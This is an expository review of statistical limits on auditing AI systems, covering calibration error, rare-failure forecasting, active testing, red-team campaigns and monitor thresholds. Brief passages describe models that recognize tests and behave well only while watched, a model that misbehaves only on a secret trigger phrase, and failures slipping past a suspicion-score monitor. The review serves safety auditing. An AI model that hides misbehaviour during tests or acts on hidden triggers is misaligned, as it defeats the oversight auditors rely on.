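The expected calibration error (ECE) is bounded, but by Wang's cube-root result it is still harder to estimate than an error rate. The cube-root rate comes from *On estimation of the Lr norm of a regression function* (Lepski, Nemirovski and Spokoiny, 1999), which studied a similar problem in a simpler setting. There, a statistician sees an unknown curve f through random noise and wants to know its L1 norm, ∫|f(t)|dt, the total area between the curve and zero. For calibration, t is the model's confidence and f(t) is the gap between that confidence and the model's accuracy.

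Suppose the true gap in a bin is μ and the auditor measures X, which is μ plus noise with a standard deviation of λ. To estimate the squared gap μ², the auditor can remove the effect of noise by subtracting λ² from X².

No such correction works for |X|. On average, |X| overestimates |μ| by about 0.8λ when μ is zero and by almost nothing when μ is several times λ, so the correction depends on μ, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. The cause is the kink at zero in the graph of |t|. The kink matters only where the gap is no larger than the noise, which in the worst case is everywhere. Each bin then contributes an error of about λ in the same direction, and the total is off by about as much as a typical estimate of the curve at a single point. Estimating one number can therefore be nearly as hard as estimating the whole curve.

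Lepski and colleagues found a way to reduce this error slightly. They replaced |t| with a sum of cosines, which have no kink. Using the first N cosines leaves an error of at most 2/(π²N), or about 0.02 for N = 10. Each cosine has an exact correction, which is to multiply cos(πkX) by

e^(π²k²λ²/2)

But this also multiplies the noise. If λ is 0.1, the factor is 1.05 for k = 1, about 139 for k = 10 and about 370 million for k = 20. The statistician can therefore use only a limited number of cosines, so the gain is small. For curves with a limited slope, the error shrinks as (n log n)^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/3), where n is the number of observations.

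The same theory explains why Lee and colleagues needed fewer labels for their calibration test. Powers with even exponents, such as t², have no kink, and Lepski and colleagues proved that with n observations, the error in the root of the average squared gap shrinks as n^(−2/5). Reaching a precision of δ therefore takes about 1/δ^2.5 observations, which matches the number of labels the calibration test needs.

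### Is the logarithmic gap still open?

Wang conjectures that the best possible rate for calibration error is (Lε/m)^(1/3), with no logarithm, and says the question has been open since 1999. The conjecture is false in the 1999 setting, because the cosine method converges faster than n^(−1/3). Lepski and colleagues also report that Korostelev announced the rate without a logarithm as optimal in 1990, but that the proof had a gap and the result was wrong.

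Calibration data differ from that idealized setting, so this doesn't strictly refute the conjecture for calibration. But Wang's one sound derivation of the cube root applies the 1999 lower bound to calibration, with ε fixed. If the two problems are similar enough for that, the faster method should apply to calibration too.

Lepski and colleagues left open whether any method could do better than theirs, because their lower bound was smaller than their method's error by a factor of log n. Han, Jiao and Mukherjee (2017), in *On Estimation of Lr-Norms in Gaussian White Noise Models*, proved that (n log n)^(−1/3) is the best possible rate for a slightly larger family of curves. They say that the gap remains for curves whose slope is limited everywhere, the family Wang uses, but they call their result "strong moral evidence" that the 1999 method is already optimal there. Wang is therefore right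 that a question is open, but the conjectured rate is already ruled out in that setting.

For MMLU's 14,042 questions, log n is about 9.5. Ignoring constants, the faster rate is equivalent to 9.5 times as many labels and would lower Wang's floor by a factor of about 2.1. On a test of this size, the constants could cancel the gain, so the faster rate matters more for the theory than for an auditor's budget.

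Two other points in Han and colleagues' paper may be more useful in practice. Their method can reach the best rate even when the auditor doesn't know in advance how smooth the curve is, whereas Wang's choice of bins depends on L. They also note that the problem is much easier when the curve stays away from zero, because the kink then has no effect. The models Wang tested on MMLU were close to this easy case, since they were overconfident nearly everywhere.

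*Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) uses a smooth approximation to build confidence intervals for calibration error. These intervals are asymptotically valid, meaning their coverage approaches the stated level as the number of labels grows. The interval for the agent that wasted 1,999 minutes would also have become accurate eventually, so an auditor can't determine from asymptotic validity alone how many labels are enough.

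### Guarantees for individual cases

So far the auditor has been estimating an average over many cases. A patient would rather know how likely the system is to be wrong about them, but this can't be estimated from any number of labels without assumptions about how similar cases relate to one another.

Suppose auditors test two systems on inputs so varied that none repeats. The first system has a 10% chance of failing on every input. The second always fails on a randomly chosen tenth of the inputs and never fails on the rest. In both audits, each test has a 10% chance of failing and earlier results don't help predict the next one, so the data look the same. But on any given new input, the true chance of failure is 10% for the first system and either 0% or 100% for the second.

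An interval that has to be valid for both systems must be very wide. For the second system, 95% coverage means containing the true failure probability for 95% of new inputs. Intervals that always include 0% cover the 90% of inputs that never fail, so to reach 95% they must also include 100% at least half the time. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves more generally that when exact inputs never repeat, intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome can't shrink to zero width, however much data there is.

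Rarer failures make this guarantee easier to meet but less useful. If the second system fails on only 1% of inputs, an interval from 0% to 1% is valid for both systems and covers the truth for 99% of inputs. The 1% it misses are the inputs on which the second system always fails. To avoid this, the auditor has to require more than 99% coverage, which makes the intervals wide again.

The result is even more severe for numerical outcomes with no upper limit, such as cost. Lei and Wasserman (2014) showed in *Distribution-free prediction bands for non-parametric regression* that a prediction interval with a guarantee at each individual input must have infinite expected length, unless that exact input has a positive probability of occurring.

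Guarantees on average are much easier to get. Suppose a monitor gives every output a suspicion score, and auditors have collected 99 known failures. They send an output to human review if it scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of those failures. If a new failure comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the bottom five and escaping review. This is a form of conformal prediction, and the guarantee holds however bad the monitor is, although a worse monitor sends more harmless outputs to review.

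The 5% of failures that escape could all be of one kind, such as every failure in Welsh. To catch 95% of the failures in any group that makes up at least 5% of all failures, auditors can reduce the overall miss rate to 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. That takes at least 399 known failures and a much lower threshold for review. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2021) showed in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can do substantially better if it has to protect every such group. Auditors who name the groups beforehand can set a separate threshold for each one, which takes only 19 known failures per group.

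An AI auditor can run a system on the same prompt a thousand times and measure its failure rate there with an ordinary standard error. Medical statisticians usually lack this option, because a doctor can't treat the same patient a thousand times from the same starting point. Repeated runs would distinguish the two systems in the example. But the auditor can't extend the result to the next prompt without assuming that similar prompts have similar failure rates. Wang's smoothness constant is an assumption of this type, applied to answers with similar confidence instead of similar prompts.

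Inputs can also repeat by chance. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, found that intervals can shrink only if the number of possible inputs is smaller than about the square of the number of labels. With a trillion equally likely prompts, shrinking the intervals takes more than a million labels. The same square-root relationship appears in Qiao's bound for the distance from calibration.

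### Failure types that nobody has seen

Auditors also want to know how many kinds of failure they have missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey missed. In *The number of new species, and the increase in population coverage, when a sample is increased*, Good and Toulmin (1956) derived a formula that uses only how often each species has appeared.

Suppose an auditor expects to see a certain type of failure a times in an audit. The chance that it doesn't appear is e^(−a), and the chance that it then appears in a further sample t times as large is 1 − e^(−ta). Multiplying these and expanding the second one gives

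e^(−a) × (ta − (ta)²/2 + (ta)³/6 − …)

Since e^(−a)a is the chance of seeing the type exactly once and e^(−a)a²/2 the chance of seeing it exactly twice, the auditor can replace these with the observed counts. If Φ₁ types appeared once, Φ₂ twice and so on, the expected number of new types is

tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

For example, an audit finds 80 failures of 50 types, of which 30 appeared once, 12 twice, six three times and two four times. In another 80 failures, the auditor should expect 30 − 12 + 6 − 2 = 22 new types. For another 400 failures, the formula gives 150 − 300 + 750 − 1,250 = −650, an impossible negative number. When t, the ratio of further failures to original ones, exceeds 1, its powers magnify the noise in the counts of types that appeared several times.

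Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Optimal prediction of the number of unseen species*, partly fixed this by giving the later terms progressively less weight. Their method can predict the number of new types in a further sample up to about log n times as large as the original n observations, and they proved that no method can predict further in general. Valiant and Valiant (2011), in *Estimating the Unseen*, found a matching limit for the total number of types. If each type makes up at least 1/k of all failures, the auditor needs about k/log k failures to estimate how many types there are. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,100 failures for k = 10,000, whereas seeing every type at least once could take about 92,000.

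The logarithm arises for much the same reason as the one in the L1 norm problem. A type goes from not existing to existing as soon as its probability rises above zero, just as the slope of |t| changes abruptly at zero. In both problems, statisticians use a smooth approximation, and noise limits how many terms it can have.

These methods can't predict far enough ahead for an AI system in wide use. If an audit of 10,000 cases finds 80 failures, log n is about 4.4, so the auditor can predict the number of new types of failure for a few times as many cases, but a billion uses would be 100,000 times as many. Better systems are harder to audit in this respect, because the same audit finds fewer failures. At a tenth of the error rate, it would find only eight, and log n would be about 2.1. The prediction also doesn't describe the new types or show whether any of them are dangerous, and it depends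 on how the auditor sorted failures into types.

### Limits from logic and computation

Some recent impossibility results about AI safety have little to do with how many cases an auditor can label. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) measures a behaviour's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that, once n is large enough, a sound formal verifier can't prove the combined statement "this behaviour complies with the policy and its complexity is above n". If it could, a program shorter than n could search through all proofs until it found one and then print the behaviour, contradicting the proof. The theorem doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant behaviour above some level of complexity, because the obstacle is proving the complexity, not the compliance. For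 example, if the policy is that answers must be under 100 words, a verifier can certify every compliant answer by counting. The theorem also doesn't depend on the AI system's capability.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can have all three properties in its title. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. The proof constructs a program that takes as input another program and a record of the AI's reasoning about it. If the record is valid and its conclusion is that the other program always halts, the new program runs the other program and returns a different output. Otherwise the new program stops. If the AI is accurate, the new program always halts, and anyone who trusts the AI can prove this. But the AI can never conclude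 this itself, because the new program, given itself and the record of that reasoning, would have to return an output different from its own. The result depends on capability only through its definition of human-level reasoning, which requires a system to solve every problem that a human can provably solve. A system could fail to meet this definition on a few contrived programs and still outperform people at everything else.

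In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) shows that checking whether a system is safe on every possible input is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof turns a logical formula into a system that is safe only if the formula is always true. Many real systems could still be easy to check. The result also applies when a small error rate is allowed, but only if that rate is below the smallest nonzero rate a system could have. With 30 or more bits of input, a system that fails on a single input can have an error rate below one in a billion, so the theorem doesn't cover the tolerance of one in a billion that Yao says society will demand. Three billion random tests without a failure would support that tolerance at any input length. Yao connects the result to capability by assuming that more capable systems can represent more complex behaviour and that society tolerates less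 risk from them.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a system that keeps proposing changes to itself and a classifier that accepts or rejects them. If safe and unsafe changes look partly alike, a stricter threshold also rejects more of the safe ones. Keeping the total expected number of unsafe acceptances finite, with a risk allowance that shrinks as a power of the number of changes, then limits the total number of improvements. This limit depends on how much safe and unsafe changes overlap, not on how capable the system is. In one example, with a million proposed changes and a total risk budget of 1, the classifier can accept about 87 good changes, compared with 500,000 for a verifier that accepts only what it can prove safe. Scrivens concedes that the asymptotic limit may not hold if the risk allowance shrinks more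 slowly.

The table compares these results, including whether each limit depends on how good the AI system is:

| Result | What it rules out | Main assumption | What escapes it | Does a better system make it worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahadur and Savage | An informative interval for an average | Losses may be arbitrarily large | A cap on losses or a known limit on their variance | Only if the system can cause larger losses |
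| Lepski and colleagues; Han and colleagues | Estimating an average absolute gap much faster than the curve itself | The gap may be close to zero everywhere | Squared gaps, or gaps that all have the same sign | Not in absolute terms |
| Lei and Wasserman; Barber | Narrow guaranteed intervals for individual inputs | Exact inputs never repeat, and similar ones may behave differently | Repeated runs, smoothness, or guarantees on average | Yes, in that rarer failures require higher coverage |
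| Valiant and Valiant; Orlitsky and colleagues | Predicting new failure types far beyond the sample | Any mixture of common and rare types is possible | More observed failures, or knowledge of which types exist | Yes, because the audit finds fewer failures |
| Hasan | Proving that a behaviour is both compliant and highly complex | A fixed, sound verifier | Proving compliance alone, where the policy allows it | No |
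| Panigrahy and Sharan | A system that is accurate, trusted and human-level | Human-level means no exceptions | Allowing a few unsolved problems | Only by definition |
| Yao | A fast check for every system, unless coNP problems are easy | Safety on every input, in the worst case | Accepting a small error rate, or simpler systems | By assumption |
| Scrivens | Unlimited improvement with limited total risk | A classifier that can't fully separate safe from unsafe changes | Proofs of safety, or some slower risk schedules | No |

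## How can auditors learn more from each test?

Auditors who draw cases at random use most of their labels on cases the system handles easily. They can often reach the same conclusion with fewer labels if they can predict where the system will fail, or if they stop testing once the answer is clear.

### Labeling more of the risky cases

Suppose a system fails on 1% of cases, and the auditor knows from past incidents that 90% of the failures occur in a particular 5% of cases, such as questions about drug doses. The failure rate is then 18% in that group and about 0.1% elsewhere. The auditor can sample the two groups separately and combine the results:

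overall failure rate = 0.05 × rate in the risky group + 0.95 × rate elsewhere

Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The estimate is right on average however the auditor divides the labels, but its precision depends heavily on the division:

| Division of 1,000 labels | Risky 5% | Other 95% | Standard error | Equivalent number of random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | about 50 | about 950 | 0.31 points | 1,000 |
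| By share of cases | 50 | 950 | 0.29 | 1,180 |
| Best division | 384 | 616 | 0.16 | 3,960 |
| By share of failures | 900 | 100 | 0.31 | 1,000 |

The best way to divide the labels, Neyman allocation, gives each group a number proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's failure rate. Here it samples the risky group about 12 times as densely as the rest. Dividing the labels by each group's share of failures gains nothing, because it leaves only 100 labels for the other 95% of cases, which is too few.

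The advantage of dividing labels this way doesn't grow as systems improve. If the failure rate falls to 0.1% and the failures stay equally concentrated, the best division makes each label worth 3.7 random ones, so the number of labels needed for a given relative precision still grows as 1/ε. The auditor also still needs about 3,000 failure-free tests from the other 95% of cases to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 there. If the auditor is mistaken and the failures are spread evenly, the 384–616 division loses a modest amount of precision, making its 1,000 labels about as precise as 680 random ones.

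Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual cases. The auditor draws each case with a probability based on how risky it looks, then weights the results to correct for this, so a case that was ten times as likely to be drawn as in random sampling counts as a tenth of a case. The danger is that a single failure among cases the auditor considered safe can sharply raise the estimated failure rate. If only 1% of the draws came from the "safe" 95% of cases, each of those draws would have a weight of 95, and one failure among them would add 9.5 percentage points to an estimate based on 1,000 labels.

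### Using another model to find the risky cases

Auditors seldom know in advance where the failures are. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that uses a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the right answers. The auditor is more likely to label a case if the surrogate's prediction disagrees with the system's answer, and importance weights remove the resulting bias from the estimate.

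Early versions repeatedly retrained the surrogate as labels came in, which takes a lot of compute for language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a few labeled examples in the surrogate's prompt and leaves the surrogate unchanged after that. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times its size. On four text-classification tasks, the typical squared error of the estimates was 32% lower than with random sampling, which would need about 47% more labels to match it. The tests estimated average log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, so the gain could be different for a plain error rate.

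The method did badly when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the testing of a model of the same size on a movie-review benchmark. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels in the benchmark. A good surrogate gives an easy question little chance of selection, so if the auditor draws one with a wrong label, the apparent failure gets a large weight in the estimate. The auditor may also fail to notice a poor estimate. Berrada and colleagues developed a way to estimate the error from a single audit, but its nominal 95% intervals contained the true error only 88% of the time.

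Importance weights caused more problems when models wrote out their answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues found that two adaptations of the weighted method did no better than random sampling. They attributed this to questions that were easy for the surrogate but not for the tested model.

One method replaces the weights with stratified sampling. A small surrogate model answers each question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of those answers varies. The auditor then labels random questions from each group. With 70 labels, this reduced the squared error by up to 28%. On average it saved 22.9% of the labels, so an auditor needed about 77 labels instead of 100. All the benchmarks had answer keys, so the savings on work that experts must grade are still unknown.

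The saving is limited partly because the method adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation. That estimate can't exceed 0.5 for right-or-wrong answers, so the method never samples one group more than about 1.7 times as densely as another, apart from rounding. This protects the auditor from a bad surrogate but would miss most of the saving in the drug-dose example, where the best ratio was 12. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines active testing with prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to correct an AI judge.

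### Does choosing cases make calibration easier to verify?

Wang claims a larger benefit for calibration. The floor of (Lε/m)^(1/3) applies when test cases are chosen at random. If the auditor can choose which confidence levels to test, the error falls to about √(ε/m) by Wang's theorem, which is the same rate as for accuracy and no longer depends on the smoothness constant L. Measuring an accurate model's expected calibration error (ECE) to within 10% of its error rate would then no longer take ten times as many labels as measuring the error rate. The number of labels would still grow as 1/ε.

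Wang tested this by resampling three models' answers to MMLU. With 2,000 labels, active testing had errors of 0.0091, 0.0092 and 0.0077 for models with estimated L of 1.41, 2.01 and 2.45. As the number of labels grew, the error shrank with an exponent 1.38 to 1.48 times that of random testing, close to the predicted 1.5.

The similar errors are only weak evidence that L no longer matters, though Wang takes them as confirmation. The floor for random testing depends on the cube root of L, so these values of L would change it by only about 20%, and their 95% intervals overlap widely. Because the models were overconfident nearly everywhere, comparing their average confidence with their accuracy on 2,000 random labels would also measure the ECE about as precisely as active testing did, with a standard error of 0.008 to 0.010.

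Wang's proof is also incomplete. The auditor first uses half the labels to learn whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each of N evenly spaced confidence levels. Where the direction is clear, absolute values cause no difficulty, and the auditor can use the other half to measure the average gap between confidence and accuracy with an ordinary standard error. The direction remains unclear where the measured gap is below two standard errors. Wang argues that these unclear levels cover only a narrow range, because the slope of the gap is limited. But a gap with a limited slope can still stay close to zero everywhere. For example, a constant gap of 0.01 has zero slope, and its direction could be unclear at every confidence level.

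With Wang's choice of N, this would be a problem for the models in the experiment. For Llama-3.1-405B and 2,000 labels, N is about 158, so each level gets about six labels. Any measured gap below about 0.32 is then unclear, and the model's average gap is only 0.12.

The proof would work if the gap crossed zero steeply and only a few times. But random testing would then reach the same rate if scores are spread evenly, so the proof would no longer show an advantage from choosing which cases to test.

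Castro, Willett and Nowak proved in *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning* (2005) that choosing each measurement in light of earlier ones can't improve the rate at which error shrinks when estimating a whole curve that is equally smooth everywhere. It helps when the difficulty is concentrated in a few places, such as the edges in an image made of flat patches. For such an image, the squared error after n measurements can shrink almost as fast as 1/n, instead of 1/√n. But an auditor who wants the ECE needs only the average size of the gap, not the whole curve, so these results don't settle whether adaptive sampling would help.

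A different method, a form of multilevel Monte Carlo, comes close to Wang's rate. The auditor picks confidence levels at random and measures most with a few labels each and a small number with many. Noise inflates the absolute gaps in the rough measurements, and the auditor uses the careful ones to estimate by how much. If the auditor doubles the labels per level from one stage to the next and gives each stage an equal share of the budget, the error is at most about √(ε/m) times the number of stages, regardless of L. The number of stages is slightly less than log₂ m.

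Wang's conclusion is therefore nearly right in theory, although the published proof doesn't establish it and nobody has shown that the logarithm can be removed. The method offers little help on current benchmarks. With as many labels as MMLU has questions, it would use about ten stages and give a bound of about 0.034, while Wang's floor for random testing is 0.025, ignoring its constant. The auditor would also need plenty of unlabeled cases at each chosen confidence level.

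### Red-team campaigns that distinguish safe models from unsafe ones

In red-teaming, the auditor can choose the whole method of attack. Kaur applies the earlier analysis of clean benchmark runs to red-teaming campaigns, using the probability that a campaign gets harmful output from an unsafe model and the probability that it does so from an acceptably safe one.

Suppose a campaign finds nothing with probability 0.1 when the model is unsafe and 0.9 when it is safe. A clean campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits, where each bit halves the odds. With a fixed list of prompts, an auditor would need about 4,400 clean results to cut the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by the same factor.

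The evidence from a campaign that finds nothing depends on how often the campaign succeeds against both unsafe and safe models. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, finding nothing reduces the odds that a model is unsafe by only a third. Five such campaigns that find nothing provide slightly less evidence than one that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If both rates are 90%, finding nothing provides no evidence.

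Kaur's rates are illustrative, and measuring real ones requires models already known to be safe or unsafe. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 18 of 20 unsafe models and 2 of 20 safe ones. The 95% intervals for the two success rates are 68% to 99% and 1% to 32%. Depending on where the true rates fall within these intervals, an unsuccessful campaign could cut the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of 2 to 80. Developers can create the unsafe models by planting faults, but planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

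If a campaign detects a problem 90% of the time when it exists and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it doesn't, three independent clean campaigns would cut the odds that the model has the problem by a factor of 729. But if a campaign always gives the same result on the same model, repeating it adds no information.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

Auditors often check results as they arrive to decide whether to continue. This invalidates an ordinary significance test, because an auditor who checks after every label and stops at the first significant result will eventually reject even a true claim. Anytime-valid methods allow the auditor to stop at any point. Many treat the test as a series of bets.

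Suppose a developer claims that a system is at least 85% accurate. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the accuracy is 75%. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67, and each success multiplies it by 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88. The average multiplier is 1 if the accuracy is exactly 85%, and less than 1 if it is higher. If the developer's claim is true, the auditor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore stop testing and reject the claim at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches $20.

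The number of labels needed depends on how wrong the claim is. With this bet, reaching $20 takes about 10 labels if the true accuracy is 35%, about 90 if it is 75% and nearly 1,500 if it is 80%. In the last case, betting on 80% instead would reduce that to about 330, so it helps to adjust the bets as results come in.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses such bets to search for groups of cases on which a system does badly. The developer claims that every group making up at least 5% of cases meets an accuracy threshold. The auditor may use earlier results to choose which group to test next, and the 5% limit on the chance of a false accusation still holds, provided the cases are drawn at random from the chosen group.

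The abstract's claim that audits can reach rigorous conclusions "sometimes with as few as 20 observations" describes favourable conditions. In a simulation based on 448 science questions, the weak group was chemistry, with 187 questions. In the most severe version, chemistry accuracy was 25% to 40%, against a threshold of 85%. An auditor who knew the weak group in advance could reject the developer's claim after 15 to 25 labels, but auditors who had to find it needed more.

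Zhou and colleagues also tested a system that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. An adaptive auditor that was not given the categories still learned to concentrate its tests on the ones with low agreement.

A small number of labels can be enough to fail a system, but not to pass it. The auditor must set a search budget, which was 40 labels in the main simulation, and Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid method can reliably declare a pass before using it up. An auditor who has found nothing after 39 labels might still find a weak group with the 40th. Even a valid pass means only that the search found no weak group. It shows that none exists only if the search strategy would eventually have found one, and auditors with poor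 strategies often passed systems that had a serious weakness.

Betting doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to show that failures are rare. The boldest bet against the claim that a system fails on at least a share p of cases is that it never fails. Each clean test multiplies the auditor's money by 1/(1 − p), and a single failure loses all of it. Turning $1 into $20 therefore takes about 3/p clean tests, as in the rule of three.

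### Extrapolating from near misses

Auditors can learn more from a test with no failures if they also record how likely each prompt was to cause one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's response to it shows a particular behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses once may have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response on another attempt.

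Auditors can estimate each prompt's probability of producing a harmful response, then look at how the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with every tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest in 100,000 will have 10⁻¹. In practice, the method transforms the ten highest probabilities to −ln(−ln p), fits a straight line to them, and extends the line to larger numbers of prompts. Extreme-value theory predicts such a line for many distributions, though not all.

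The researchers tested this with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, or 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

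The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

Most of these experiments calculated the probability of one specific response directly from the model, without sampling or grading any outputs. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword. About 75% of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The test required at least a million responses, so the method needs an automatic way to recognize the behaviour.

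Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had measured, and always drew both sets from the same source. Their method doesn't address prompts from a new source, and it can't predict a failure if the measured prompts show no sign of it. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, an auditor can't learn about that phrase from the ten riskiest ordinary prompts.

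Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events in much smaller models. They estimated how often models with one, two or four layers would choose a particular next token when given random text. The tokens' true probabilities, which the researchers obtained from about 4.3 billion runs, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these events.

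One approach, importance sampling, searched for inputs likely to produce the token and then corrected the estimate for the bias this search introduced. Another split the model's internal activations into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, turning 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works if the two parts are independent. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling usually did best. But importance sampling requires the exact probability of each input, and it fails if the search finds no input that produces the token.

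*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that this failure was common for the rarest tokens, for which importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't have, to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu developed a scoring rule that can handle estimates of zero without this adjustment.

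They also proposed an estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps that each have a one in ten chance. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token and generates new ones near them. The estimate is accurate only if the method models typical activations accurately.

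Parulekar and Liu found that the best estimator depends on which errors matter most. When overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad, the step-by-step method performed better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates were much worse, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate, a bias that an auditor looking for catastrophic failures might prefer. But these experiments covered only single tokens from models with at most four layers, and nobody could check such estimates against billions of samples if a person had to judge each output.

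## What can auditors do when testing cannot settle the question?

Auditors cannot run enough tests to settle some questions, however well they choose the tests. Ruling out a failure rate of one in ten million takes 30 million clean tests, and a model that recognizes every test may never fail one. In such cases, auditors need a different kind of evidence or must make a more modest claim.

### Looking inside the model

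White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights, internal activations or training records as well as its outputs. Wang argues that this does little to help an auditor check calibration, which is "a property of the model-world interface". For example, a weather model's weights determine which days get a 70% forecast of rain, but not whether it rains on 70% of those days. The same weights could be well calibrated in one climate and badly calibrated in another, so the auditor still needs labels, which in this case are records of whether it rained.

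Under Wang's theorem, an auditor with m fresh labels has an error of at least about √(ε/m), whatever records the developer hands over. This is right for weights, but the theorem also covers training data and logs, which can contain labels. If the logs include results on 100,000 labeled validation cases that resemble real use, an auditor with 1,000 fresh labels effectively has 101,000, and the minimum error is about ten times lower. The auditor would have to check that the developer hadn't also used those cases to adjust the model.

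White-box access is more promising for questions about the model itself, such as whether it has recognized a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need it because a deceptive model that can recognize tests could appear harmless in all of them.

Srivastava calculates what an auditor could learn with a probe, a program that reads a model's activations and guesses whether some hidden condition is present. In the example of the car that fails in snow, the probe would guess whether the car's software is in its snow mode. Its quality, γ, is the share of snowy trips it flags plus the share of other trips it correctly leaves unflagged, minus 1. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. To estimate the failure rate in use to within r, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, Srivastava's bound requires

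18 ln(12/η) / (γ²r²)

cases from use, and as many again from testing. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of trip, γ is 0.8. A precision of five percentage points with 95% confidence then takes about 61,700 cases of each kind.

The probing auditor in Srivastava's paper bypasses the limits of black-box testing because they have cases from actual use, which the black-box auditor did not have. Srivastava credits the probing, but by the same inequality the paper uses, an auditor who labels about 740 random cases from use and counts the failures gets the same guarantee without looking inside the model.

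The bound also has errors. If only one test trip in 10,000 is in snow, 61,700 test trips include about six snowy ones, too few to measure the failure rate in snow. Srivastava's correction for the probe's mistakes also gives the wrong answer, even with unlimited data. If the condition holds in 10% of cases, both in testing and in use, and the model fails in exactly those cases, the estimate with the same probe converges to 1.2% instead of 10%.

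A probe can still save labels if the auditor uses it to estimate how many of an owner's trips are in snow. Suppose it flags 90% of snowy trips, mistakenly flags 10% of dry ones, and flags 42% of this owner's trips overall. The share of the owner's trips in snow is then (0.42 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 40%. If deliberate tests show that the car fails on 20% of snowy trips and no dry ones, its failure rate for this owner is about 8%. The auditor doesn't have to label any of the owner's trips, but must know the probe's error rates and assume that the car fails as often in the owner's snow as in the test snow.

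### Outputs that come with a proof

Auditors can also check each output instead of estimating how often outputs are wrong. Hasan proposes that AI systems provide each output with a certificate, which is a proof that the output complies with a stated policy. A simple program can then check the proof.

Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions, gets 1,000 wrong, and supplies valid proofs for 8,000 of its 9,000 right answers. A proof checker accepts those 8,000 and sends the other 2,000 to a person. If the system gets worse, the person has more to review, but the accepted answers are still correct. The auditor therefore has to trust the checker and the definition of a correct answer, while the error rate affects only how useful the system is.

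The incompleteness theorem in Hasan's paper doesn't rule out proofs of compliance, so certificates don't need to get around it. The paper presents them as a way to do so, but they can't, because a statement with no proof has no certificate.

The main limitation of these proofs is that someone has to write the policy in a formal language. In one of Hasan's examples, an autonomous vehicle must avoid collisions. A proof can show that the planned path avoids every object in the software's description of the scene, but if the camera missed a cyclist, the car can still hit the cyclist even though the proof is valid. Nobody knows how to write a formal policy for questions such as whether medical advice is kind and sensible.

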